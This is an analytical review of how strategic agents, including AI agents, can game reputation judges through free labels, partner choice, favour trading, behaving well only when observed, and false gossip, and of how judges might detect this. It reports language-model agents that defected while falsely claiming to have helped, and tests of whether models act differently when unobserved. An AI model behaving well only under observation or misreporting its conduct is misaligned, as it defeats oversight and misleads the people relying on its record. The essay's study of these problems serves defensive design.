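Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a rule whose accuracy is arbitrarily close to the best possible when costs are *separable*. This roughly means that each set of features has its own cost, and switching from one set to another costs the Contestant the difference, as with the books. For costs in general, they prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was little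 gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was only roughly right.

The Jury and the Contestant are still the usual starting point, for example in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026). In *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, Podimata (2025) points out that the standard model generally assumes the judge knows the agents' costs and the agents know the judge's rule. Real agents seldom fully know the rule, and researchers have no standard way to model what agents do know.

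### Gaming and improvement

Hardt and colleagues treat every change of features as gaming, because they grade the verdict on the Contestant's original features. This makes sense for unread books, but less so for an agent that responds to a bar of 69 jobs by completing 19 more. Podimata describes research that separates *causal* features, which change an agent's true quality when the agent changes them, from *proxy* features, which don't. For example, studying more makes a student better qualified, but moving to a school where it is easier to rank near the top of the class does not.

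The same feature can respond to both kinds of effort, though. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, therefore apply the distinction to effort. In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. The evaluator sees only the features these actions produce and wants a scoring rule that makes the agent put its effort into the right actions.

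Their main example is a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. The student can study, which raises both scores, or cheat on the test, or copy the homework. Say a unit of studying adds 2 points to each score, a unit of cheating adds 3 to the test and a unit of copying adds 3 to the homework. Dishonesty is then the quickest way to raise either score. The teacher can still make studying the best choice by giving the two scores suitable weights, *t* for the test and *w* for the homework. Studying beats or equals cheating if

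2*t* + 2*w* ≥ 3*t*,

which means that *t* is at most twice *w*. By the same calculation, it beats or equals copying if *w* is at most twice *t*. Any weighting in which each score counts for between a third and two thirds of the grade will therefore do.

This stops working if dishonesty becomes productive enough. Suppose cheating and copying add 5 points per unit of effort instead of 3. The student can then replace a unit of studying with 0.4 units of cheating and 0.4 of copying, get the same scores, and use the remaining 0.2 units to raise them further, so no weighting can make studying worthwhile.

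Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this sort of substitution is the only obstacle. If some mix of other actions takes less effort and scores at least as high on every feature, no rule that rewards higher features can get the agent to choose the intended action. If there is no such mix, a weighted sum of the features is enough. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to judges that only pass or fail an agent, which is closer to a good or bad label, and to agents that don't fully understand the rule.

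The result favours features that are easy to improve together through honest work but take a lot of effort to fake together. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention restaurants on a review platform. A restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, while better food brings in both reviews and visitors. A judge of AI agents could similarly combine customer ratings with repeat business. But it would need to know roughly how much effort each kind of fakery takes, and would have to revisit the weight it gives each measure whenever faking became easier.

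Judging agents only by features they can't change would prevent gaming, but it would also give them no reason to improve. Kleinberg and Raghavan reject it as a general goal for this reason.

### An agent that cooperates only because it is judged

An agent might help every time the norm calls for it, but only because a judge is watching. If the judging stopped, it would never help again. All the help on its record is real, so it's unclear whether the agent earned its good label or gamed the judge.

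An agent that helps only to raise its score has earned a good label by Kleinberg and Raghavan's standard. Their evaluator wants the agent to put effort into particular actions, and they explicitly allow for agents that have no reason to do so apart from the score. Theories of indirect reciprocity often assume agents like this. The agents in Zhu and colleagues' model are purely self-interested, so they help only for the sake of their reputation, and the reputation system is working as intended when it keeps them helping.

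The model in Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) points to the opposite answer. They define an agent's *natural action* as what it does when its record doesn't affect the judge's decision, and they assume the judge is trying to estimate that action. This agent's natural action is to refuse. Its whole record is a response to the judge, which is what they mean by gaming.

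The disagreement is about whether the agent is gaming the judge, and the answer depends on which conduct the label is meant to measure. The good label is accurate for a buyer who wants to know if the agent will cooperate under the same judge. But a buyer who plans to give the agent unmonitored access to private data needs to know its natural action, and the label is badly misleading about that. If the label covers only judged conduct, it seems reasonable to say that this agent isn't gaming the judge and that anyone who reads more into the label is making a mistake.

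An agent that cooperates only to protect its reputation is less reliable than one that also cares about others, even when the judge is watching. If its reputation is worth 10 to it, it will defect whenever a single defection gains it more than 10. An agent that also counts 40% of the victim's loss as its own would defect only if it gained more than 10 plus that 40%. If their records contain only small favours, the two agents could look alike until the stakes rise.

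People seem to take motives into account. Giardini and colleagues write that observers may discount a good act if they think the actor wants to manipulate their opinion. The four-number norms have no entry for motive, so a judge that follows one can't make this adjustment.

Judging can also make motives harder to detect. Kleinberg and Raghavan observe that assessment can both identify the best performers and motivate people to perform better, but these aims conflict in the example with *V* = 10. If the judge requires three acts, everyone performs three, and the judge can't tell from the record who is an imitator. If the judge requires four, the imitators stop helping, so the judge can identify them, but the average number of acts per agent falls from three to two when half the population are imitators.

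### When agents differ in their ability to game

In Spence's example and the faked-jobs example, the judge can sort agents perfectly because they differ in only one respect. In the jobs example, every agent pays 0.1 to fake a job. Suppose instead that some agents pay 0.05 and others pay 0.2. With the bar at 69, agents who pay 0.05 can get in with 30 real jobs, while those who pay 0.2 need 60. The judge now accepts some agents with 30 real jobs and rejects others with 59, and moving the bar can't correct both errors.

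Frankel and Kartik study this problem in a model where the judge gives each agent a score instead of accepting or rejecting it. An agent has a natural action η and a gaming ability γ, and its observed record is

*x* = η + *m*βγ.

Here β is the record's weight in the judge's score, and *m* measures how easy the record is to manipulate. Agents inflate the record more when the score depends more heavily on it, and those with high γ inflate it most.

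The record becomes more informative when the judge relies on it less. For example, suppose *m* = 1 and there are two agents, one with η = 5 and γ = 1, the other with η = 2 and γ = 4. If β = 1, both have a record of 6, and the judge can't tell them apart. If β = 0.5, their records are 5.5 and 4, and the better agent is ahead.

A judge that ignored the record completely would get no benefit from this information, so the best weight lies somewhere in between. Suppose η and γ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and *m* = 1. The score is β*x*, which differs from η by (β − 1)η + β²γ, so the mean squared error is

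(1 − β)² + β⁴.

| How the judge sets the weight | β | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the record | 0 | 1.00 |
| Takes the record at face value | 1 | 1.00 |
| Keeps updating β to fit the latest data | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Minimises the error, allowing for gaming | 0.59 | 0.29 |

In this case, taking records at face value is as bad as ignoring them. Most of the improvement comes from updating, in which the judge repeatedly estimates how well records predict natural actions and adjusts β until it matches the estimate. Frankel and Kartik's main result is that the judge can do even better by setting β below that point. A small reduction from there makes the score fit the existing data slightly worse, but it discourages gaming, and the gain in information is larger than the loss. They illustrate the result with weights of 0.7 and 0.6, which are close to the values in the table.

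The judge has to commit to the lower weight, which is difficult. Once agents have adapted to β = 0.59, their records are reliable enough to justify a weight of about 0.74, so the judge will be tempted to raise it. Frankel and Kartik add that competition can make this commitment impossible, because a bank that underuses credit data loses out to other banks. Buyers who compute their own scores from a shared ledger, as under ERC-8004, face a similar problem. Each buyer does best by using the ratings fully, but the ratings would be more reliable if all buyers could agree to rely on them less.

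Higher stakes make the problem worse. Doubling the value of a good score makes agents respond twice as strongly, which has the same effect as doubling *m*. The judge's smallest achievable error then rises from 0.29 to 0.46. Higher stakes are easier to deal with when agents differ only in their cost per act. If *V* rises from 10 to 30, the judge can still separate the types perfectly by setting the required number of acts anywhere between 11 and 30.

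In *Muddled Information* (2019), Frankel and Kartik show more generally that higher stakes make an agent's behaviour more informative about its gaming ability and less informative about its natural action. They also find that letting more observers see agents' actions can leave the existing observers worse informed. A reputation is worth more to its holder when many marketplaces consult it, so sharing it more widely could make it less accurate for everyone.

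## What each judging norm lets a strategic agent gain

A record of help can distinguish cooperators from imitators only if each recorded act requires a large enough sacrifice from imitators. The judging norm affects the size of that sacrifice because it determines which acts count. Under two of the four norms, an agent can earn a good label with an act that requires no sacrifice.

### The cheapest good label

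Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, an agent can get a good label without giving up anything, by refusing a bad recipient. Under Image Score and Shunning, a refusal never earns a good label, so the agent has to give up *c* each time it earns one.

Suppose an agent never helps anyone, the judge makes no errors, and the label depends only on the agent's latest act. Under Image Score and Shunning, the agent always has a bad label. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, it has a good label whenever its latest recipient was bad. If it meets recipients at random and one in ten is bad, it has a good label a tenth of the time. If it can choose its recipients, it can always choose bad ones and so always have a good label.

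The table shows what this is worth when *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and one recipient in ten is bad. In each round the agent acts once as a donor and once as a recipient, and everyone else helps every recipient with a good label and no one else. The honest agent helps good recipients and refuses bad ones.

| Norm | Cheapest act that earns a good label | Cost | Honest agent, random partners | Constant defector, random partners | Constant defector, chosen partners |
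|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Score | Helping anyone | 1 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Shunning | Helping a good recipient | 1 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple Standing | Refusing a bad recipient | 0 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Stern Judging | Refusing a bad recipient | 0 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 5 |

The last three columns give the average payoff per round. Under Simple Standing, the honest agent receives 5 in every round and gives up 1 to help in nine rounds out of ten. A defector that chooses its partners avoids only that loss, so it gets just 0.9 more per round. The recipients that an honest agent would have helped lose a total of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 per round, which is five times what the defector gains.

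Some language models can already do this arithmetic. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.1 reasoned that refusing to help would gain it 1 immediately but lose it 5 per round later through a bad reputation, so it decided to help. The agent couldn't choose its partner. If it could have picked a recipient with a bad reputation under Simple Standing, the same reasoning would have favoured refusing, which would still have gained it 1 without harming its reputation.

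### Choosing whom to refuse

A defector can earn a good label without cooperating if it refuses to help recipients with bad labels, and other defectors can be those recipients. Podder and colleagues describe how two agents with bad labels who meet and refuse each other both get good labels under a norm such as Simple Standing or Stern Judging. Each can then fool a cooperator.

Labels become less informative as defectors spread. Suppose a share *d* of the population never helps, the rest are honest, and all partners are random. Only defectors ever have bad labels. If a defector has a good label a share *y* of the time, the share of recipients who are bad is *d*(1 − *y*). A defector has a good label exactly when its last recipient was bad, so *y* = *d*(1 − *y*), which gives

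*y* = *d* / (1 + *d*).

Each defector has a good label about 9 percent of the time when defectors make up a tenth of the population, and a third of the time when they make up half. In a population where nobody ever helps, half of all agents have a good label at any moment. The equations in *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model* (Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta, 2013) also give one half for this case.

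Stricter norms can stop defectors from recovering this way. Under four of the leading eight norms, an agent with a bad label keeps it after refusing to help a bad recipient. Podder and colleagues found that these four norms could restore cooperation even when most of a simulated population started as constant defectors. The other four, which include Simple Standing and Stern Judging, began to fail when defectors made up 25 percent of the starting population and agents could copy anyone. The threshold was 40 percent when agents copied only their neighbours.

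But all of the leading eight let an agent that is already good keep its label after refusing a bad recipient. A defector that chooses its partners can therefore help one good recipient, losing *c* once, and refuse bad recipients from then on. If the judge labels newcomers good, the defector can skip the initial help.

The trick is much less profitable when both agents can give and receive help in every meeting. In Podder and colleagues' simulations, both agents decide at the same time whether to help, so an agent that meets only bad partners gets no help. It has to meet a good partner to benefit from its good label, and if it refuses that partner it gets a bad label. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, a defector under Stern Judging could alternate between exploiting a good partner, for a gain of 5, and refusing a bad one, for a gain of 0. Its average of 2.5 per meeting is well below the 4 that two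 honest agents each earn. The danger is greatest where agents give in some meetings and receive in others, as when an agent sells to some customers and buys from different suppliers.

In groups, one bad member may excuse a refusal to help several good ones. Wei and colleagues found that the most robust norms for their common-pool game all let a good player hold back when exactly one of the others is bad. An agent that uses this excuse also withholds its contribution from the good players, but they hold back too, so the agent can't profit from them in the same round.

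To detect this kind of partner choice, a judge has to record each recipient's reputation at the time of the refusal and whether the agent chose the meeting. It also has to record help and justified refusals separately, because Simple Standing gives a good label for either helping or refusing bad recipients, but only helping is evidence that the agent ever gives anything up.

One remedy is to let a justified refusal leave the label unchanged. People may already judge this way. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) reports scenario experiments in which participants rated such refusals as neither good nor bad. With only two labels, this has the same effect on refusals as the four stricter norms, so an agent could still keep benefiting from a single act of help. The judge could prevent that by letting a good label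 lapse after, say, ten rounds without help. The agent would then give up an average of *c*/10 per round to keep the label, still far less than honest agents give up.

### Trading favours

Under Image Score or Shunning, an agent must help to get a good label, but it can choose whom to help. Suppose two real agents, A and B, take turns helping each other. Each loses *c* and receives *b* in every exchange, so with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1 each gains 4 overall. As long as both have good labels, each is helping a good recipient and keeps its label under all four norms. Their net loss per act, *K* in the signalling condition, is −4, so they benefit from helping however many times the judge requires.

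If agents A and B both start with bad labels, the norm determines how easily they can earn good ones. Under Image Score and Simple Standing, each becomes good with its first favour. Under Stern Judging, A can become good without doing a favour, by refusing to help B, and B can then become good by helping A. Shunning is the hardest because nothing an agent does to a bad recipient earns a good label, so one of them has to help a good outsider first.

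A and B really do help each other, and they may have no wish to deceive anyone. They would probably help each other without a judge. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied pairs of agents that learn by trial and error and meet repeatedly, without reputations. Two such agents can sustain cooperation by helping after any round in which both helped or both refused. This is stable if the agents value the next round's payoff at more than *c*/(*b* − *c*) of the same payoff now, which is 25 percent here. A's record of helping B is therefore good evidence of how A treats a partner that can retaliate, but little evidence of how it treats strangers.

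A and B can also refuse outsiders at little risk. If the label depends only on the latest act, A can refuse a stranger and restore its label with its next favour to B. If the judge uses the share of helpful acts, one refusal among fifty acts leaves A with a score of 98 percent.

A judge can look for favour trading by recording who helped whom and how much of each agent's help went to agents that helped it in return. It can't rely on repeat business, which is otherwise hard to fake, because A and B produce it at a profit. Counting only the first act of help to each recipient would limit A and B to credit for one act each, but eleven agents who all trade with one another could get credit for ten each, still at a profit. The rule would also penalise honest agents with loyal customers. A differs most clearly from an honest agent with a regular partner in how it responds to strangers, so the judge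 also needs a record of the requests that each agent turned down.

An agent could invent its partner instead of finding one, but then nobody receives *b* and all it gains is the label.

### Acting well only when observed

A strategic agent may also help only when the judge is watching. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015), in *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*, work out when this benefits the agent. In their model, a share *p* of meetings are public, and the judge sees all of them. The rest are private, and the judge sees each with probability *q*. If it doesn't see a meeting, the donor's label stays the same. An honest agent helps good recipients in both settings, while a hypocrite helps them only in public.

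Consider an agent with a good label that meets a good recipient in private. If it refuses, it saves *c*. With probability *q* the judge finds out, and the agent then loses *b* in each round until the judge sees it behave well. The judge sees any given meeting with probability

*s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*,

so the agent has to wait 1/*s* rounds on average. Its expected loss from refusing is *qb*/*s*, and helping is the better choice if

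*c* < *qb*/*s*.

With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, if half of all meetings are public, the judge needs to see more than 11 percent of private meetings for honesty to be the better strategy. If four fifths are public, it needs to see almost 17 percent. If only one in ten is public, 2.5 percent is enough. More public meetings therefore make private refusals safer, because an agent that gets caught can repair its label sooner.

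Ohtsuki and colleagues checked 256 norms, which can judge public and private conduct differently. Honest behaviour can be stable under nine of them, all built from Simple Standing, Stern Judging and Shunning, while hypocrisy can be stable under 48. They also offer a cynical reading, in which the honest agent helps in private only because the risk of discovery makes it worthwhile.

Hypocrisy is even safer when the agent can choose its partners. If the judge catches it refusing in private, the agent can immediately refuse a bad recipient in public. Under Simple Standing or Stern Judging, this restores its good label after one round without helping anyone. Its expected loss from a private refusal falls to *qb*, so the judge now has to see more than *c*/*b*, or 20 percent, of private meetings to deter private refusals. The share of meetings that are public no longer matters.

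Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta arrive at the same threshold from different assumptions. Partners in their model are random, but a cheat that escapes discovery gets the same credit as if it had helped, so it can also recover quickly. The threshold applies to a population that is honest to begin with. If other agents already cheat with probability *h*, the chance of discovery under norms like Simple Standing and Stern Judging has to exceed

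*c* / (*b*(1 − *h*)).

That is 40 percent when *h* is one half. When *h* reaches 80 percent, even the certainty of being discovered no longer reduces cheating. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta cite the Yámana of Patagonia as a human example of selective visibility. The Yámana routinely shared food and punished those who didn't, but people still cheated when they caught something easy to hide.

To detect hypocrisy, a judge has to record how much conduct it did not observe, and should not treat silence as good behaviour. It also needs an independent view of private meetings, such as random audits at a rate above the threshold. It can test the agent directly too, as Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) do with language models in *SODE*. They tell a model either that its choice will go on a public record that future partners can see, or that the choice is anonymous and unrecorded. The difference in cooperation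 rates measures how much being seen affects the model's choices. Each test lasts one round, so the model can't be cooperating to keep the same partner's goodwill. A large difference is strong evidence of selective behaviour, but a small one is less reassuring, because a model that doubts the promise of anonymity has reason to behave as it would in public.

### Helping when it is cheap

A judge that counts acts gives the same credit for help of any size. Suppose an agent agrees to ten requests at a tenth of the usual size and refuses two full-sized ones, all from good recipients. It has helped in 10 of 12 cases, or 83 percent, but has provided only a third of the help requested and given up only a third of what an honest agent would have.

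The judge can correct this by recording the size of every request, including those the agent refused, and weighting acts by size. The agent above would then score 33 percent.

But a judge can't tell from size alone what the agent gave up. An agent with idle computers at night might provide the full benefit of 5 at a cost of 0.1, and refuse the same request during the day, when it would cost 1. Its night-time help is valuable, and a market should probably encourage it, but the record is misleading as evidence that the agent will help when its cost is high. To tell the difference, the judge would need to know the agent's cost on each occasion, which usually only the agent knows. The judge can use the times of requests and refusals instead, since an agent that refuses whenever demand is high is probably choosing to help when its cost is low.

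### Cooperation and exploitability

These results suggest that the norms that sustain cooperation best may also be the easiest to exploit. Simple Standing and Stern Judging both give free labels, and they produced more cooperation than Image Score and Shunning in Pires and colleagues' simulations with public reputations. In *The Other Side of the Coin*, Glaubitz and Fu (2024) find a similar trade-off when the judge also updates the recipient's reputation after each meeting. Forgiving rules for recipients increase cooperation in their model but also make the population more vulnerable to defectors.

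The leading eight show that the trade-off isn't strict. In Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta's calculations, with *b* twice *c* and donors mistakenly failing to help 1 percent of the time, all eight earn about 99 percent of the highest payoff possible at that error rate. Only four of them let a bad agent regain a good reputation by refusing to help another bad agent, so a judge can remove that way of recovering with almost no loss of cooperation.

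Removing free labels altogether lowers the payoff more. Another stable strategy that Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta found uses a norm that gives a bad label for every refusal, whoever the recipient is, and earns about 91 percent of the highest payoff. Honest agents lose their good label whenever they refuse a bad recipient, so about one agent in ten is bad at any time, compared with one in a hundred under Simple Standing. In this model, protection against free labels reduces the payoff by about 8 percent.

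None of this tests a defector that chooses its recipients. Pires and colleagues' agents can only help everyone, help nobody or help the good, and they can't choose whom they meet. Ohtsuki and colleagues compare 16 ways of acting, and Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta compare 4,096 combinations of acting and judging, but both pair agents at random. Geng and colleagues' agents learn from experience how to act, but they don't learn to select recipients. Each of the leading eight remains stable if these agents value the future enough. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) also starts from random pairing.

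*Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) has the closest model, in which donors can search their group for a recipient with a good record. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, searching raised cooperation under Image Score from 52 to 96 percent, because donors no longer had to choose between helping a defector and damaging their own reputation. Under a version of Simple Standing, cooperation rose from 85 to 96 percent, so the more complicated norm lost its advantage. The effect was weaker when searching reduced a donor's chance of acting at all, but even when each rejected partner cut that chance by 90 percent, cooperation under Image Score was 72 percent.

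In Roberts's model, constant defectors always get random partners because, he explains, they never give, so it makes no difference whom they meet. That is true under Image Score, where every refusal leads to a bad score, but not under his version of Simple Standing, where refusing a known defector leaves the score unchanged. A newcomer that refused only defectors would keep its neutral starting score and could still get help from agents willing to help newcomers. But donors searching for somebody with a positive score would pass it over, which suggests that a label kept without helping anyone is less useful when donors can choose too and look for evidence of actual help.

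No published model appears to let defectors choose recipients to suit the norm, so the claim that the best norms are the easiest to exploit is untested for the agents that could exploit them most. Roberts's results suggest that where honest agents can choose their partners, a judge could use Image Score, which gives good labels only for helping, and lose little cooperation. This works only if donors can ignore a defector. If a defector can make a direct request and the judge records the refusal, honest agents again have to choose between giving up *c* to help and accepting a bad label.

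## False reports about other agents

An agent may get a bad label for turning down a known defector, but it may also get one for something it never did if somebody misinforms the judge. Most judges don't observe every meeting, so they depend on reports from customers, partners and bystanders, who can have their own reasons to make another agent look better or worse than it is. Researchers call any information about an absent third party gossip, whether or not it is true or flattering. False gossip includes undeserved praise for a defector as well as false accusations against an honest agent.

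### Errors and lies

Reporters also make mistakes, but mistakes affect agents more or less at random, while liars choose their targets. Suppose 5 percent of satisfied customers complain by mistake. Every honest agent with 100 customers gets about five complaints, and the judge can learn to disregard that many. If a rival controls ten of one agent's customers, that agent gets about 15 complaints and stands out. Collecting more reports reduces the effect of chance, but not the effect of the lies if the rival still controls a tenth of the reports.

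Lying can also become more common. Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, point out that a successful lying strategy will spread, whereas models usually set a fixed error rate in advance. Giardini and colleagues argue that simulations of unreliable gossip give conflicting results because reputation systems can withstand a fixed rate of error but can collapse under strategic lying.

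### When a lie pays

Wu and colleagues model a reporter who tells a listener about a target before the listener and target meet. The reporter knows whether the target is a cooperator or a defector, and the listener believes whatever the reporter says. The reporter takes no part in the meeting but has a stake in both the listener and the target. A stake of 0.5 means the reporter gains half a unit for every unit that party gains, and a negative stake means the reporter gains when that party loses.

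In the donation game, a listener that hears the target is good gives up *c*, and the target gains *b*. If *V*ₜ is the reporter's stake in the target and *V*ₗ its stake in the listener, calling the target good pays when

*V*ₜ*b* > *V*ₗ*c*.

The table shows what this means when *b* = 5 and *c* = 1.

| Reporter | *V*ₜ | *V*ₗ | Gain from calling the target good | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend of the target | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | Good |
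| Friend of both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Good |
| Friend of the listener | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Bad |
| Friend of the listener, rival of the target | −0.2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | Bad |
| No stake in either | 0 | 0 | 0 | Either |

The condition doesn't depend on whether the target is a cooperator. A reporter that considers only these stakes gives the same report either way, so the listener can learn about the reporter's loyalties from the report but nothing about the target.

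The result is this stark because a listener in a single donation game loses *c* by helping anyone, good or bad, so it has no use for the truth about the recipient. If the judge followed Stern Judging, the truth would be of some use, because helping a bad recipient would damage the listener's own label.

The truth is also useful when two agents consider a joint project. Suppose each gains 3 if both work, an agent that works alone loses 1, and an agent that does no work gains nothing. An accurate recommendation is worth 3 to the listener and an accurate warning is worth 1, so a broker that earns a share of the listener's profit and has no stake in the target does best by being honest. If the broker is also the target's rival, with stakes of 0.5 in the listener and −0.5 in the target, it will lie about a good partner. Honesty would raise the broker's payoff by 1.5 through its share of the listener's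 gain, but lower it by 2 because the target would end up 4 better off (gaining 3 instead of losing 1).

Wu and colleagues find the same pattern across four games. A reporter tells the truth if the truth helps those it wishes well and hurts those it wishes ill, and lies if the truth does the reverse. It needs to estimate how much each party stands to gain or lose only when the truth would have mixed effects.

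Few experiments have tested this, because most studies of gossip gave participants no reason to lie. Giardini and colleagues describe one exception, in which gossipers lied roughly twice as often when they competed with each other. The lies had no discernible effect on how much people trusted each other. Some lies exaggerated how much the target had contributed, apparently to encourage others to be generous in return.

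### When nothing rewards honesty

*Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) simulates a population of 100 agents who have no stake in the agents they report on, and so no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. A donor can help, refuse to help, or punish the recipient. Punishment costs the donor 1 and the recipient 4. Reputations are private, but between games agents ask one another about third parties and adopt whatever opinion they hear.

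If reporters make only honest mistakes, this exchange of opinions corrects those mistakes. By the paper's estimate, when one agent in a hundred has the wrong opinion of somebody, about 67 exchanges are enough on average for everyone to agree on the right one.

Számadó and colleagues then let each agent report its real opinion, call everyone good, call everyone bad, or say the opposite of what it believed. At the start, at least 80 percent of agents were honest, and at least 80 percent helped good recipients and refused or punished bad ones. Both the reporting and the helping strategies could then evolve. The table shows how often cooperation was still above 5 percent after 10,000 generations, in 1,700 runs for each norm and starting point, with *c* = 1 and *b* between 1 and 5.

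| Norm | Runs with cooperation left, starting at 80% | Runs with cooperation left, starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Standing | 96 | 107 |
| Shunning | 89 | 105 |
| Image Score | 2 | 2 |
| Stern Judging | 0 | 0 |

False reports first undermine agreement about an agent's reputation. Suppose 80 percent of reports about an agent are favourable. A reporter that always says the opposite of what it believes will usually have heard that the agent is good and will therefore tell others that the agent is bad. The minority opinion keeps growing, whether or not it is correct, and further talk no longer produces agreement.

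Cooperation then fails because donors can't tell whom to help. If μ is the probability that an agent has the wrong reputation, rewarding good agents works only as long as

1 − 2μ > *c*/*b*.

With *c* = 1, the population can tolerate errors in up to 40 percent of reputations when *b* = 5, but only 10 percent when *b* = 1.25.

In this model, sending a report, whether honest or false, has no effect on the reporter's payoff, so the shares of honest and dishonest reporters drift at random. The mix of reporting strategies also looked random at the end of the runs. A judge should therefore worry about false reports even from agents with no motive to lie, because honest reporting can disappear when nothing favors it.

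Image Score almost always failed here, although Pires and colleagues, whose model has no lies, concluded that only norms near Image Score sustain cooperation when reputations are private. Számadó and colleagues observe that the two more durable norms, Simple Standing and Shunning, give a donor the same label whatever it does to a bad recipient. Image Score may also have done worse because cooperators in these runs punished recipients they thought were bad, and the norm gave them a bad label for it. A false accusation could therefore damage the reputations of listeners who acted on it, as well as that of the accused.

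An AI judge could do better than these agents, which adopt the latest opinion they hear and never learn who misled them. Számadó and colleagues suggest that reports could be kept honest by a shared interest between reporter and listener, by consequences that outweigh the benefit of lying, or by the ability to check reports. They doubt that checking would work among strangers who meet once, because whoever checks a report could also lie about the result. A judge avoids that problem for any acts it can observe itself.

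### What an accusation tells the judge

An accusation's value as evidence depends on how often honest agents are falsely accused. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents are defectors, and other agents accuse 80 percent of the defectors.

| Share of honest agents falsely accused | Honest agents accused | Defectors accused | Chance that an accused agent is a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 40 | 68% |
| 20% | 190 | 40 | 17% |

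Getting from the first row to the second takes 171 more false accusations, or three or four from each defector. These lies protect the defectors even though none of them mentions a defector, and it doesn't matter which honest agents they target. If the judge labels every accused agent bad, it now condemns 190 honest agents. If it requires guilt to be more likely than innocence, it can no longer act on a single accusation, and all 40 accused defectors keep their good labels.

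The judge could wait for more accusations. If each reporter independently accuses defectors 80 percent of the time and honest agents 20 percent of the time, two accusations raise the chance of guilt to 46 percent and three raise it to 77 percent. But two accusers who have agreed on a story, or two accounts with one owner, provide no more evidence than one accuser. An accurate accusation can also mislead the judge if somebody provoked the act it describes.

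The stakes in Wu and colleagues' model suggest which reports deserve more weight. A rival's accusation might be true, but the rival would have made it even if it were false. Praise from a rival, or criticism from an ally, is more likely to be honest because it goes against the reporter's interests. A judge that knows who competes with whom can weigh reports accordingly, provided agents don't learn to disguise their interests.

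### Cross-checking and social bonds

In *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, Samu and Takács (2021) tested two possible remedies with 234 students in Budapest. In each round, students played two Prisoner's Dilemma games, each with a different partner. Each player earned 1,500 forints if both cooperated and 500 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 2,000 and the other nothing.

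After five rounds, the students could also send each other happy, neutral or sad faces about other players, and rate how much they trusted each player on a scale from 0 to 100. Their pay now depended partly on how their average rating compared with five rivals' ratings. Each point of difference was worth 20 forints in high-competition sessions and 2 forints in the others. In some sessions, a student who received a message could ask another player about the same target (cross-checking). In others, the student could send a message back to the sender, as a simple form of social bonding. A control group could do neither.

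| Condition | Average cooperation |
|---|---|
| Control | 41.8% |
| Social bonding | 40.3% |
| Cross-checking | 30.9% |
| High competition | 43.7% |
| Low competition | 31.7% |

Neither remedy sustained cooperation, which rose to 52 percent when gossip began and had fallen to 30 percent by the last round. Students sent more negative messages about rivals than their other information about those players would explain. Cross-checking stopped this only when competition was low. Cross-checking also made people more cautious, so they sent fewer positive messages about trusted players and gave lower ratings overall. They often received contradictory answers about the same person.

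Samu and Takács also found that, apart from the bias against rivals, messages reflected how the target had played, and that students cooperated more with those who had cooperated before. Listeners disregarded negative messages from people they distrusted. High competition even increased cooperation, presumably because students had more to gain from a good rating.

However, the experiment is a weak test of profitable lying. A negative message lowered the listener's rating of the target by about 5 points. In a session of 20 people, this reduced the target's average rating by roughly 0.27 points and the five rivals' average by about 0.05. Even with high competition, the sender gained only about 1 forint per round, compared with 500 for defecting against a cooperator. The students were harsher about rivals despite this small gain. The differences in cooperation between the remedies are also uncertain,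 because each combination of conditions had only two sessions.

Checking a report against one other source is probably not enough, particularly if that source may have the same motive as the first. A judge can keep a record of each reporter's accuracy, test some reports against acts it has observed, and penalise reporters it catches lying. Reporters then have reason to be honest if the expected penalty exceeds what they would gain by lying. A lie could be worth a lot to a rival about to lose a large contract, so the penalty may need to be large.

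### Gossip among language-model agents

In Zhu and colleagues' version of the donation game, recipients publish a message about each donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Without these messages, the four reasoning models they tested never helped. With messages and no fixed last round, DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode helped every time, o4-mini 98 percent of the time, Kimi-K2 73 percent and Qwen3-235B 69 percent. The rate for GPT-4o mini, a chat model, rose from 36 to 99 percent.

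Ordinary agents in this experiment had no reason to lie. The proof that honest gossip can sustain cooperation relies on a recipient's payoff not depending on what it reports. The recipient therefore neither gains nor loses by lying, as in Számadó and colleagues' simulation. Unlike the agents in that simulation, language models don't start by choosing what to say at random, and their training may incline them to describe an act accurately. The experiment also ran for far fewer rounds than the simulation, with no selection among ways of reporting.

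Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the public messages with their own experience and stopped helping agents that kept defecting. But the attackers' own defections exposed them. An attacker that helped everybody and lied about one competitor would give that competitor's partners much less evidence of its dishonesty, and this experiment doesn't show whether they would notice.

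In another variant, donors could also make false claims about their own conduct. Strong reasoning models mostly stayed honest and cooperative. Some weaker models defected but claimed to have helped, which lowered their payoffs in the long run.

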